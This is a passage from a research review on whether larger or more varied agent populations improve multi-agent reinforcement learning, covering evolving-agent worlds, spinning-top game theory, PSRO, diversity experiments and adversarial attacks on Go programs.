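| 256 × 256 | 38% | 25% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 37% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 37% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Sighted agents did no better in larger worlds on either measure, but blind agents did much worse. As the researchers note, the advantage of sight therefore grew with scale. The blind agents tended to cluster in the corners, which may explain part of their decline, since larger worlds still have only four corners.

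Crowding can't explain any benefit of scale here, because the sighted populations settled at one agent per 15 to 17 cells at every world size. Each agent had about as much room in a world of 63,000 agents as in a world of 1,100. Results varied less from run to run in larger worlds. At 128 × 128, the average population of blind agents ranged from 545 to 1,082 across four runs. At 1,024 × 1,024, it ranged from 20,004 to 24,745.

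Like lifetimes in Neural MMO, both measures depend on the other agents present. Kills per attack could fall in a large world because the agents there had become better at avoiding attacks. Only a shared test would settle whether larger worlds produce more skilful agents, and it would also need many more runs. Bejjani and colleagues found that repeating a run with the same random seed does not reliably give the same result, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time.

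### Smaller persistent worlds and later work

Hamon and colleagues came closer to testing skill directly. Their world was 200 × 400 cells, and food regrew faster near remaining food. As in Bejjani and colleagues' world, agents received no reward and reproduced when they kept enough energy. After the run, the researchers placed 50 evolved agents, each alone, in small test worlds with different amounts of food.

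Nine of the 50 left food uneaten when it was plentiful, which would have let it spread in the original world, and ate more readily when it was scarce. In a second test, the researchers let agents reproduce, so rivals soon appeared. Average consumption per agent rose, but after an initial rush the groups slowed down again and spread out near the food. The agents had evidently evolved to respond to other agents as well as to the food supply.

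Because Hamon and colleagues used one world size, they cannot show whether a larger population would have produced more of these flexible foragers. In three of five runs, the food and the population grew so fast that the system collapsed, and the researchers had to tune the settings to find a stable system. Their detailed analysis covers one run, so it shows what a surviving population can do but not how often populations develop these abilities.

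*JaxLife* varies the number of agents from 32 to 256. Its agents eat, reproduce with mutations, send messages and can program robots that fertilise the land. Most populations stayed at the maximum number the program allowed, so this cap limited their size more than the food supply did. The larger populations quickly learned to eat almost constantly, but the population of 32 did not. Large-scale patterns, such as diagonal strips of cultivated land, appeared only with more agents.

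In the largest population, of 256 agents, energy use rose and fell sharply because the agents exhausted their main food source, and the land became less fertile over time. These agents paid almost no attention to one another's messages, while in smaller populations attention to messages gradually increased. Below 256 agents, each agent used about the same amount of energy whatever the population size. Adding agents thus helped a very small population learn to eat, but it didn't keep improving how well each agent lived. Lu and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the initial conditions.

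In an interview for *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the study by Bejjani and colleagues, said larger populations help mainly because "you're less likely to get wiped out by something pathological early on". That explanation fits the slower extinctions in large worlds better than it fits the idea that agents learn from crowding. The team is now working on worlds that spread across several graphics processors, but Walsman does not yet know whether more advanced behaviour needs a huge world or only a small, well-designed one.

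*Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) introduces another simulator for large evolving populations, in which flexible chains swim through a fluid. Its four experiments test swimming, folding, the evolution of movement and the speed of the program, but none varies the number of competing agents.

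## Why the number of different opponents might matter

Every agent in Bejjani and colleagues' worlds had its own network, so larger worlds also had a greater variety of opponents. Game theory suggests that this variety matters even if extra crowding does nothing, because a learner that faces too few different strategies can get trapped in a loop like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

### Going round the loop

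If a learner plays rock-paper-scissors and trains each new version of itself to beat only the latest one, it goes from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. Each version always beats the one before it, so training seems to be going well.

If each new version must beat Rock, Paper and Scissors at once, the learner cannot go round the loop, because no move beats all three. Training then stops in rock-paper-scissors, which has no other moves. In a game with better strategies outside the loop, the learner would have to find one of them.

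### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, asked how many opponents a learner needs to escape such loops. Their answer starts from transitive strength, or how well a strategy does against strategies in general. In a purely transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so there are no loops. Rock-paper-scissors is the opposite extreme, because no strategy is stronger overall than the others.

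"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that the games people enjoy lie between pure contests of skill and games like rock-paper-scissors. Practice has to pay off, so experienced players beat beginners, but players of similar strength also need different styles that counter one another. Style matters less as players improve, so the strongest strategies form few loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while middling strategies form many. At the bottom are a few strategies that lose to almost everything, usually on purpose. If height stands for strength and width for the amount of looping, the game looks like a spinning top.

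The middle of the spinning top, where strategies beat one another in cycles, can be enormously wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove this for Go using strategies that identify themselves through their opening moves. Each player fills one half of the board, and the order in which it places its stones encodes about 1,000 bits, enough to identify one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Both players then know which strategy they face, and they resign or play to win according to a table fixed in advance. The table can set any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies.

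These strategies are weak, and nobody would play Go this way. But there are so many of them that no population could cover every loop in the game, so a useful guarantee has to rely on the loops getting shorter as skill increases.

### Layers and a guarantee

Czarnecki and colleagues simplify the spinning top into a layered game to get a guarantee. Each strategy belongs to one layer and beats every strategy in the layers below, so loops occur only within a layer. The layers widen from the bottom up to a maximum and then narrow.

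The learner uses fixed-memory fictitious play, which keeps a population of fixed size, finds a new strategy that beats every member, and replaces an existing member with it. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process converges if the population is at least as large as the widest layer. If some members are above the widest layer, the population only needs to be as large as the layer its strongest member is in.

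In the proof, a newcomer has to beat the strongest member of the population, so it cannot come from a lower layer than that member. It can come from the same layer only a limited number of times, because once the population contains the whole layer, nothing in that layer beats every member. The next newcomer must then come from a higher layer.

A made-up game with 13 strategies shows how this works:

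| Layer | Number of strategies | Results within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 1 | None |
| 2 | 3 | As in rock-paper-scissors |
| 3 | 5 (A to E) | Each beats the two before it, so C beats B and A, and A beats E and D |
| 4 | 3 | As in rock-paper-scissors |
| 5 (weakest) | 1 | None |

Suppose the population starts with the weakest strategies and always replaces its oldest member with the weakest newcomer that qualifies. With one member, it climbs to layer 4 and cycles there forever. With two members, it gets out of layer 4, because no strategy there beats two others, but it can get stuck in layer 3, where C beats A and B, D beats B and C, and so on round the circle.

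A population of three reaches the strongest strategy. Once it contains A, B and C, no strategy in layer 3 beats all three, so the next strategy added comes from layer 2. After two strategies from layer 2 have joined, only the strongest strategy beats them both.

The proof guarantees success only for populations of at least five, the size of the widest layer, but three is enough here. A population of m that replaces its oldest member can cycle forever within a layer only if the layer has at least 2m + 1 strategies, because each strategy must beat the m that joined before it and lose to the m that join after it. Five strategies can therefore keep a population of two cycling, but not a population of three. A population about half the size of the widest layer can be enough.

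Which member is replaced also matters. If each newcomer replaced the newest member, even a population of five could cycle forever in layer 3, because the other four members would always be weak. Czarnecki and colleagues' formal statement does not specify which member to replace, but their experiments replace the oldest.

If the guarantee holds in real games, a learner that starts with good strategies needs fewer opponents. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that imitating human players or adding search to a program lets training begin at a higher skill level, where there are fewer styles of play to cover.

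### Nine games

Real games do not have such clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clusters instead. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium is a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average. The strategies in this mixture form the top cluster. Removing them and finding the equilibrium of the remaining strategies gives the next cluster, and this repeats until no strategies are left.

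In the 13-strategy game, the clusters are exactly the five layers. In real games, a higher cluster as a whole does at least as well as a lower one, but some of its members may lose to strategies in lower clusters. If a population contains an entire cluster, any strategy that beats every member provably comes from a higher cluster.

They looked for the spinning top shape in StarCraft II and eight small board games: Tic-Tac-Toe, a reversed version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex, two sizes of Go and two of Quoridor. Tic-Tac-Toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies, so they had to sample. For each board game, they created 2,000 search programs that looked different distances ahead, including some that tried to lose, and removed duplicates. For StarCraft, they used 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game. They found the shape in all nine games.

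The researchers then tested population size by starting with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replacing the oldest with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations went round in loops in every game. Larger ones became stronger but still got stuck, and above a critical size almost all runs reached the strongest strategies. No population size helped in an artificial game made only of loops, and a population of one was enough in a purely transitive game.

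These results support the theory, but in the experiment a newcomer only has to beat the population on average, which is easier than beating every member, as the proof requires. Suppose a population has one strategy from layer 2 of the 13-strategy game and two from layer 4. A newcomer from layer 3 beats two members and loses to one, so it qualifies on average although it is weaker than the best member. The proof therefore no longer rules out the population getting weaker.

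The experiment also involved no learning, since each newcomer came from a list of existing strategies. It does not show whether neural networks trained by reinforcement learning would find the same strategies.

The spinning-top shape may partly reflect how the researchers sampled strategies. They got the same shape from a random game, in which each strategy has a random strength and a random advantage or disadvantage against each opponent. Most of its strategies had middling strength, so most loops formed among those. But they also analysed Tic-Tac-Toe without sampling, and the loop length their proof guarantees fell rapidly as players looked further ahead.

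### A billion games of chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion games between people on two chess websites. They divided players into bands by rating and treated each band as one strategy. For each pair of bands, they averaged the results of games with each side playing White.

Both their measures, the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way loops, peaked at ratings between about 1300 and 1700. They then repeated Czarnecki and colleagues' population test. Training converged when the population had 50 or more members, which fits the theory because the clusters were never much larger than 50.

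However, the smallest population that converged did not always match the size of the largest cluster. Sanjaya and colleagues give two reasons. First, covering a whole cluster guarantees that the next newcomer is stronger, but not that the population will go on to cover the higher clusters. Second, the guarantee of convergence applies to games with strict layers, and Nash clusters are only a looser version of these. The size of the largest cluster is therefore a rough guide to how many opponents are needed.

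The amount of chess data also makes the evidence for a spinning top look stronger than it is. Each rating band averages over thousands of players with different styles, which can hide loops between individual styles. Chance can also create loops between bands of nearly equal strength. Where two bands had played no games against each other, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result predicted by the Elo rating formula, which allows no loops. Such gaps are probably most common at very high and very low ratings, which would make the top look narrow at both ends even if it were not.

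Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, found a similar dependence on the amount of data. The main pattern they extracted from 4.7 million online games between strong chess players was fully transitive once they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. StarCraft results were less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. The chess result is consistent with the spinning top, which predicts few loops among strong players, but it suggests that sparse data can make a game look more cyclic than it is.

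### Who trains against whom

Populations of the same size can learn very different things depending on who plays whom. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) represents these matchups as an interaction graph, which specifies the opponents each agent learns from. These links can run one way, so that A trains to beat B while B trains to beat C.

Training against more opponents can be worse. In a transitive game, which Elo assumes, getting better against one opponent means getting better against all, so updates from different opponents never conflict. In a game with loops, such as Rock Paper Scissors, practice against Rock pushes a learner towards Paper, which makes it worse against Scissors. If it trains against all three at once, the updates can cancel out and it learns nothing.

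The study compared nine graphs of who trains against whom, using populations of four agents. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where agents can play each move well or badly, agents that all trained against one another tended to end up with the same strategy, because they all had the same objective. Agents arranged in a one-way cycle covered more of the strategies. More diverse populations tended to perform better, both in this game and in Blotto, where players divide troops between battlefields.

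StarCraft II gave a different picture. Garnelo and colleagues trained four agents for each of five graphs, using one of the game's three races and one map:

| Who trains against whom | Best agent's average win rate | Unit types the population built | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone against everyone | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| A cycle, plus one agent that trains against all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
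| Each agent against its own past versions | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| Mostly against opponents the agent already beats | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| A one-way cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |

The win rates are against a fixed set of test agents. In StarCraft, training everyone against everyone did best, and the cycle, which worked well in the simple game, did worst. Four agents that never played each other did almost as well as four that trained together. Changing which agents played each other moved the win rate by up to 17 percentage points at the same population size, so an experiment that adds policies has to keep the matching rule fixed.

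### How many policies does a learner need?

Researchers have since made the theory more precise and questioned whether a learner needs a population at all. One family of methods trains each new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the existing policies, then adds it to the population. The basic version is double oracle, and the reinforcement learning version is policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

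*Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that double oracle can need a huge number of policies even when one is enough to play perfectly. In its example, two players each pick a number, and the larger one wins a point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. Perfect play is to always pick the highest number allowed. But each policy that double oracle adds goes at most one above the highest number so far, so if players choose 20-digit binary numbers, it takes over a million steps to reach the highest one.

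In this game a larger number always wins, so there are no loops and variety is not the problem. Czarnecki and colleagues' guarantee that a population will converge therefore does not cover how long convergence takes. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play, even in very large games.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study which policy to add next. They measure a population by its population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its members can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the values are:

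| Population | Population exploitability |
|---|---|
| One Rock | 1 |
| 128 Rocks | 1 |
| Rock and Paper | 1/3 |
| Rock, Paper and Scissors | 0 |

The best mixture of Rock and Paper plays Paper two-thirds of the time. An opponent can still win a third of a point per game by playing either Paper or Scissors.

Many methods choose the next policy using only results between current members of the population. For any such method, Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a game with N strategies in which it either never converges or must first add all N. They also prove that a different way of choosing could solve these games in at most S + 2 rounds, where S is the number of strategies in an equilibrium. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three, that is at most 5 rounds instead of 99.

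The faster way of choosing opponents is impractical because it requires knowing the results of the whole game in advance. The practical method trains several candidates and adds the one that most reduces the population's estimated exploitability. It reached lower exploitability than earlier methods with the same amount of play. Choosing opponents well can therefore reduce the number needed, and adding more can make up for choosing them poorly.

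Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, challenge the practical need for populations. They agree that plain self-play can go round in loops, but they tested self-play methods that discourage a policy from becoming too predictable. One of these updates its policy πₜ as follows:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

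Here q(A) is the value of action A, and KL measures how much two policies differ. The first term favours actions that win. The second keeps the policy close to a reference policy ρ, such as one that acts at random, and the third limits how far the policy moves in one update. A learner that plays too much Rock will still shift towards Paper, but the last two terms make the shift smaller, so the learner can settle near playing each move a third of the time.

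The study included over 7,000 training runs on five two-player games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of Tic-Tac-Toe in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games are small enough that exploitability can be calculated exactly. Methods based on a growing population, including PSRO, did not outperform well-tuned self-play.

The disagreement is largely about whether one policy can randomise. Czarnecki and colleagues assume that each strategy is deterministic, so covering a loop takes several of them. Their justification is that neural network policies tend to become almost deterministic during training. Rudolph and colleagues' methods counteract that tendency, and a single randomising policy can then replace a whole population. It is less clear whether this also works in games as long and complex as StarCraft, because nobody can calculate exact exploitability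 there.

### Different opponents and crowded worlds

These results concern the number of different strategies a learner faces, not the number of agents in its environment. If 128 agents all play the same way, like the 128 Rocks, they count as one opponent. Saved versions of a single policy count as different opponents if they play differently, so the strategies don't have to come from separately trained networks.

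The theory is also hard to extend to many players. In a two-player game, one strategy either beats another or does not, but in Neural MMO, whether one agent outlives another can depend on all the others. Survival is also not zero-sum, since two agents can both live longer by keeping apart. Even Nash clustering becomes impractical because, as Bertrand and colleagues point out, finding an equilibrium is considered intractable beyond two-player zero-sum games.

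A larger population can reduce looping even when it adds no variety. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes two populations that evolve against each other at rock-paper-scissors. Fifty individuals are already plenty to cover the three moves, but populations of 100 stayed closer to the equilibrium than populations of 50 in tests with ten random seeds per size. Each individual played a fixed share of the opposing population, so individuals in the larger populations played more matches, which made the measure of their fitness more reliable.

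Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested varied opponents in Core War, a game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model wrote and modified programs to find one that did well against the champions of the last K rounds. Each new program ran in the same memory as all of those champions.

Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way loops between champions by 77%, as the theory would predict. The researchers also tested champions one-on-one against 317 programs written by people. The share they beat or tied rose over the rounds at every value of K, including 1, so the programs became more robust against unfamiliar opponents even without a longer list of past champions to face.

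In every run, the search for a new champion could start from any of the earlier ones, so even the runs with K = 1 kept some information about old strategies. Raising K from 1 to 10 also increased the number of programs in the arena from 2 to as many as 11. Filling the arena with ten copies of the latest champion would have shown how much of the drop in loops came from crowding alone.

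## Experiments that vary only the number of policies

Variety and crowding rose together in the Core War experiment. Researchers can separate them by fixing the number of players in each game and changing only the number of policies that supply those players. The most thorough study of this kind is *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Charlie Beattie and Richard Everett. Extra policies produced better agents in two of the study's four games, and in both the largest gain came from adding the second policy.

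### Four games with a fixed number of players

All four games take place on small grids. In HarvestPatch, six players collect apples that grow back only while other apples remain nearby. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a cramped map, gaining a point for each goal they reach and losing one for each collision. In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver tomato soup for a shared reward. In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to steal each other's flag.

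McKee and colleagues trained groups of 1, 2, 4 and 8 policies in every game, and also groups of 16 in Capture the Flag. In each episode, they assigned every agent a policy drawn at random from the group, with replacement. The number of concurrent agents and their density did not depend on the number of policies. With eight policies, Overcooked still had two cooks, but a policy was partnered with a copy of itself an eighth of the time, instead of always as with a single policy.

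Each group trained on a single level, meaning one map layout, until its rewards plateaued. The researchers repeated this with five levels per game, or 20 in Overcooked, and used the same levels for every group size so that an easy level could not favour one size over another. Every policy got the same number of training steps whatever the size of its group, so a group of eight used eight times as many steps in total as a lone policy.

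For the test, the researchers mixed agents from different groups. One agent joined five from another group in HarvestPatch, seven in Traffic Navigation and one in Overcooked. In Capture the Flag, a pair from one group played a pair from another. The 2021 Neural MMO experiment lacked this kind of test. The test was limited because the agents from other groups had all been trained with the same method, and every agent played on a level it had trained on.

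### Did more policies mean more variety?

The researchers devised a measure called expected action variation to find out. They played episodes with every group, saved a sample of the situations that came up, and recorded how often each policy chose each action in them. If two policies have action probabilities p and q in the same situation, the difference between them is

½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all the actions a. If one policy steps forward 80% of the time and turns left 20% of the time, and the other does each half the time, the difference is 0.3. Averaging over situations and over pairs of policies gives a number between 0, when all the policies behave identically, and 1, when no two ever choose the same action. A lone policy scores 0 by definition.

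| Policies | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |

Variety rose with the number of policies in all four games. The measure is an average over pairs, so adding policies does not automatically raise it, and eight separately trained policies would score about the same as two. The table therefore shows that a typical pair in a group of eight differed more than the pair in a group of two. McKee and colleagues suggest that the variety comes from random starting weights and independent exploration, but those should affect a group of two just as much. Training in a larger group seems to push policies further apart, and the study does not identify the cause.

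The measure can also count differences that do not matter. Two policies that walk around opposite sides of a wall to reach the same apple differ at every step, but no other player would need to respond to them differently.

Variety can also rise without extra policies. In a side experiment, the researchers gave four HarvestPatch policies a second motive, to keep a target balance between their own reward and everyone else's. Expected action variation was 0.30 when all four had the same target, the same as without the motive, and 0.37 when each had a different target.

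### Gains in two games out of four

The scores against mixed groups were:

| Policies | HarvestPatch reward | Traffic Navigation reward | Overcooked reward | Capture the Flag Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1,042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1,123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1,145 |

In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, the number of policies made no detectable difference to scores. However, scores varied so much between the five runs that the test might have missed a real change of 10% in either game. Comparing scores level by level would have been more sensitive, since every group size used the same levels, but the reported analysis treats the runs as unrelated.

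In Overcooked, the average reward rose by half from one policy to eight, or roughly five more bowls of soup per episode. Most of that gain came from adding the second policy. The differences between one policy and four, and between one and eight, were statistically significant, but those among two, four and eight were not, even with 20 runs of each.

Lone policies in Overcooked did poorly mainly with unfamiliar partners. In another experiment from the same study, they earned about 360 on their training level when paired with copies of themselves, compared with 200 here. The averages cover different numbers of levels, but the gap is large, and even the groups of eight did not reach 360.

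In Capture the Flag, the group of 16 policies rated 394 Elo points above the single policy, so under the Elo formula it should win about 91% of matches between them. The larger group's expected win rate falls with each doubling, from 74% for two policies against one to 65% for four against two, 61% for eight against four, and 53% for 16 against eight. The study gives no margin of error for the ratings, so the last doubling may not have improved play.

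These diminishing returns are partly arithmetic. A lone policy meets only itself. Adding a second policy replaces half of those meetings, while going from eight policies to 16 replaces only another sixteenth. Growth in expected action variation slowed in a similar way. In Capture the Flag, it rose by 0.19, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.04 over the four doublings, while the Elo rating rose by 185, 106, 81 and 22 points. The rating thus followed the added variety fairly closely, although each doubling added twice as many policies as the one before.

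Variety alone does not guarantee a benefit. Policies in HarvestPatch became more varied than those in Capture the Flag but gained nothing from it. The benefit may depend on how closely one player's best action is tied to another's habits. A cook who expects to be handed tomatoes will fail with a partner who expects the same, whereas a player picking apples can mostly do the same thing whatever its neighbours' style. The study did not test this explanation.

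### More levels compared with more policies

McKee and colleagues also varied the number of levels, from 1 to 10,000, while training only one policy at a time. They then tested the policies both on a level that all of them had trained on and on 100 levels that none of them had seen. The Overcooked rewards below are for two copies of the same policy, and the Elo ratings come from matches between policies:

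| Training levels | Capture the Flag Elo, training level | Capture the Flag Elo, unseen levels | Overcooked reward, training levels | Overcooked reward, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 | 359.7 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 | 345.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 | 351.8 | 103.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 | 296.6 | 244.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 | 284.4 | 274.0 |

These ratings come from a different pool of players, so only the gaps between them can be compared with the earlier ones. On unseen levels, the gap between training on 1 level and on 10,000 is 1,111 points, far more than the 394 points between 1 policy and 16. Even on the level that every policy had practised, policies trained on 100 levels rated 641 points higher than those trained only on that level, despite spending about a hundredth of their training time there.

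Single-level training may explain part of that surprising result. Capture the Flag maps vary in size, and the researchers suggest that a policy stuck on one large map rarely finds a flag and so learns little, while a policy that trains on many maps starts with some easy ones. All the comparisons between different numbers of policies used a single level, so some of the benefit of extra policies might disappear once agents train on varied maps, though the study didn't test this.

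More levels improved performance on unseen maps in all four games and needed no extra training steps per policy, although reward on the training levels fell by a fifth in Overcooked. A designer with only enough training steps for one policy would still gain more from varying the map than from adding partners, at least in these games.

### How long an attacker needs

None of the agents in these four games was tasked with finding another policy's weaknesses. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, measured how the number of training opponents affects how hard a policy is to exploit. Gleave and other colleagues had previously shown that in simulated two-robot contests, an attacker could learn to beat a self-play policy with 3% as many training steps as that policy had used. One winning tactic was to fall over and curl into a ball, which confused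 the victim.

In the new experiments, a policy called the protagonist trained against n opponents. The opponents had identical networks and goals and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between updating the opponents against a frozen protagonist and updating the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. Each game still had two players. The protagonist trained for 25 million steps, as did each opponent.

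The researchers then froze each protagonist and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps, usually with five protagonists and three attackers for each. They counted the steps an attacker needed before it did better than the protagonist.

Czempin and Gleave trained protagonists against 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents in Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a light beam. They then trained attackers to beat the protagonists. Attackers overtook protagonists trained by self-play after fewer than 15 million steps on average, or 60% of the protagonist's own training. The number of steps attackers needed generally rose with the number of opponents the protagonist had trained against, though the results were noisy. With 80 opponents, attackers needed almost twice as many steps as they did against self-play.

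Training 80 opponents and a protagonist takes 81 times as many steps as training one policy, or about 2 billion in total, but this defence made the attacker's training less than twice as long. An attacker needing 30 million steps would use about 1.5% of the defender's total, while an attacker on a self-play policy needs up to 60% of the steps used to train that policy.

The result in Laser Tag also depends on when the attackers stop training. Attackers that kept training eventually outperformed the protagonists on average, but attackers trained against self-play policies got worse after about 20 million steps. By the end, the self-play policies looked more robust. The researchers suspect that training an attacker against a self-play policy is unstable. If so, the self-play policies looked more robust only because the attack was weak. Some self-play policies were also much harder to beat than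 others, while the protagonists varied less.

In Simple Push, one player tries to get close to a target that only the other player can identify. Training against two opponents protected the protagonist as well as training against 16. Attackers needed at least as many training steps as the protagonist had, whichever protagonist they faced, and with twice as many steps as the protagonist they still won only by a small margin. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents a policy needs depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Simple Push has a handful, and Laser Tag allows more variation. This fits Czarnecki and colleagues' argument that a population has to be large enough to cover a game's loops, but two games are too few to establish a rule.

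The researchers also had to modify Simple Push before the attacks worked, by adding a channel through which players could send each other meaningless symbols. With 50 or more possible symbols, attackers found ways to confuse their victims, but with fewer than 25 they did not. Policies can therefore have weaknesses in parts of the game that have nothing to do with winning it.

### Attacks on Go programs

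Go has offered a much harder test of the same idea. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups, and then captures the ring. It works even when KataGo examines 10 million positions before each move. One of the researchers learned to do it by hand and beat several superhuman programs. (Go researchers call this a cyclic attack because of the ring's shape. It has nothing to do with strategies that beat one another in a loop.)

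Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to fix the weakness. One was KataGo's official defence, in which a small share of its self-play games start from positions typical of the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing power as the defence had.

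Another defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers from earlier rounds. However, a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions beat it 81% of the time, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. The third defence, changing the type of neural network, did not help either.

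Each of the nine successive attackers continued training from the previous one's weights, and all used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that a human would find the versions about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next. They suspect that self-play is one cause, because a program that only faces an opponent with its own strengths and reasoning has little reason to explore. They did not test this by training KataGo against many independent attackers at once, so the Go results show that training against a sequence of similar opponents failed, but not that a varied population would succeed.

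### Eight strategies in one network

All the policies in these experiments had separate networks. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) instead stores a whole population in one network. The network takes an extra input describing the mixture of opponents it has to beat, and changes how it plays accordingly. NeuPL adds a new strategy only when the equilibrium mixture of the existing strategies includes the latest one, so the population may end up smaller than the maximum the experimenter sets.

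Researchers compared four limits on the number of strategies in a population playing running-with-scissors. In this game, two players who can see only a small area around them collect rocks, papers and scissors, then confront each other and compare what they hold. A good player works out what its opponent is collecting from which items are missing. Populations with higher limits were harder to exploit, but raising the limit above eight added little. The number of strategies in use levelled off at 12 even when the limit allowed more.

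This plateau might mean that the game has only about a dozen useful strategies, or that the learner could not find more. Liu and colleagues favour the second explanation, and another of their experiments supports it. They froze a mixture of the first four or seven strategies and trained new agents to beat it. Agents with random starting weights failed even after long training, but agents that inherited part of the population's network succeeded. A better learner might therefore have found more than 12 useful strategies.

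Shared weights also helped at equal population size. A NeuPL population of eight exploited populations of eight policies that PSRO had trained separately, even when the PSRO policies had received twice as many training updates. Populations of the same size can thus differ considerably in strength, depending on how well each policy has learned basic skills. In simulated two-a-side football, where skill matters more than style, NeuPL ended up training each new strategy mostly against the one before it, which is close to ordinary self-play.

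Two DeepMind systems from 2019 did much to raise interest in large populations, but neither isolates the number of policies. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. They credited the agents' ability to adapt partly to computer-generated levels, and their method also adjusted the learning algorithm's settings during training. The AlphaStar league for StarCraft II grew to nearly a thousand agents, but its members had different objectives, so the league was designed to be more varied as well as larger. When systems like these beat self-play, the result shows that the combined methods work, but not how much population size contributed.

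### When a single policy is enough

Rudolph and colleagues found that growing populations did not outperform well-tuned self-play, and they counted training differently from the studies above. They tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms on each of five games, then reran the best five settings with ten new random seeds. Each run lasted 10 million steps. Self-play can use all of them to train one policy, but PSRO has to divide them among the policies it trains one after another.

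PSRO did poorly in three of the games. In a version of Hex where players cannot see each other's moves, it found perfect play with only some random seeds. In the McKee study, each added policy got its own full amount of training. Both results can be true if extra policies help when they bring extra training and hurt when they have to share a fixed amount.

The researchers acknowledge that their result may not generalize. Four of the five games they used are similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of successors. All the methods also seemed to be still improving at 10 million steps, so a population might catch up in a longer run.

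Cooperative games should be harder for a single policy, because nothing pushes two copies of it to change once they find a routine that works. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether varied maps can replace varied partners.

In one simple game, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward for standing on different green squares. Self-play agents settle on a convention, such as the red agent going up and the blue agent going down, and fail with a partner that learned the opposite. Agents that train with a population of partners can learn to respond to either convention, but they fail if the squares move. A single policy trained by self-play on randomly placed squares and starting positions scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout it had never seen, where perfect adaptation would score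 0.955. The agents trained with a population of partners did worse, even though they had trained on that layout.

Experiments in Overcooked gave a similar result on a larger scale. The researchers wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens and trained every method for 3 billion steps. The population method, fictitious co-play, trains one agent with many self-play partners saved at different stages of their learning. It scored zero on 100 new kitchens because each of its agents had learned only one kitchen. The single policy trained on varied kitchens coped with both new kitchens and new partners. It also beat fictitious co-play on the five standard kitchens, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

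In a test with 80 people on two of the hardest kitchens, the single policy again scored higher than fictitious co-play. Participants also found it less frustrating than the other agents and collided with it less often. But a third method, E3T, which had trained on those kitchens, scored higher still. E3T doesn't use a population either. It adds randomness to the partner's actions during self-play and trains the agent to predict what others will do. The two best methods therefore each used one policy and got variety from a source other than a population.

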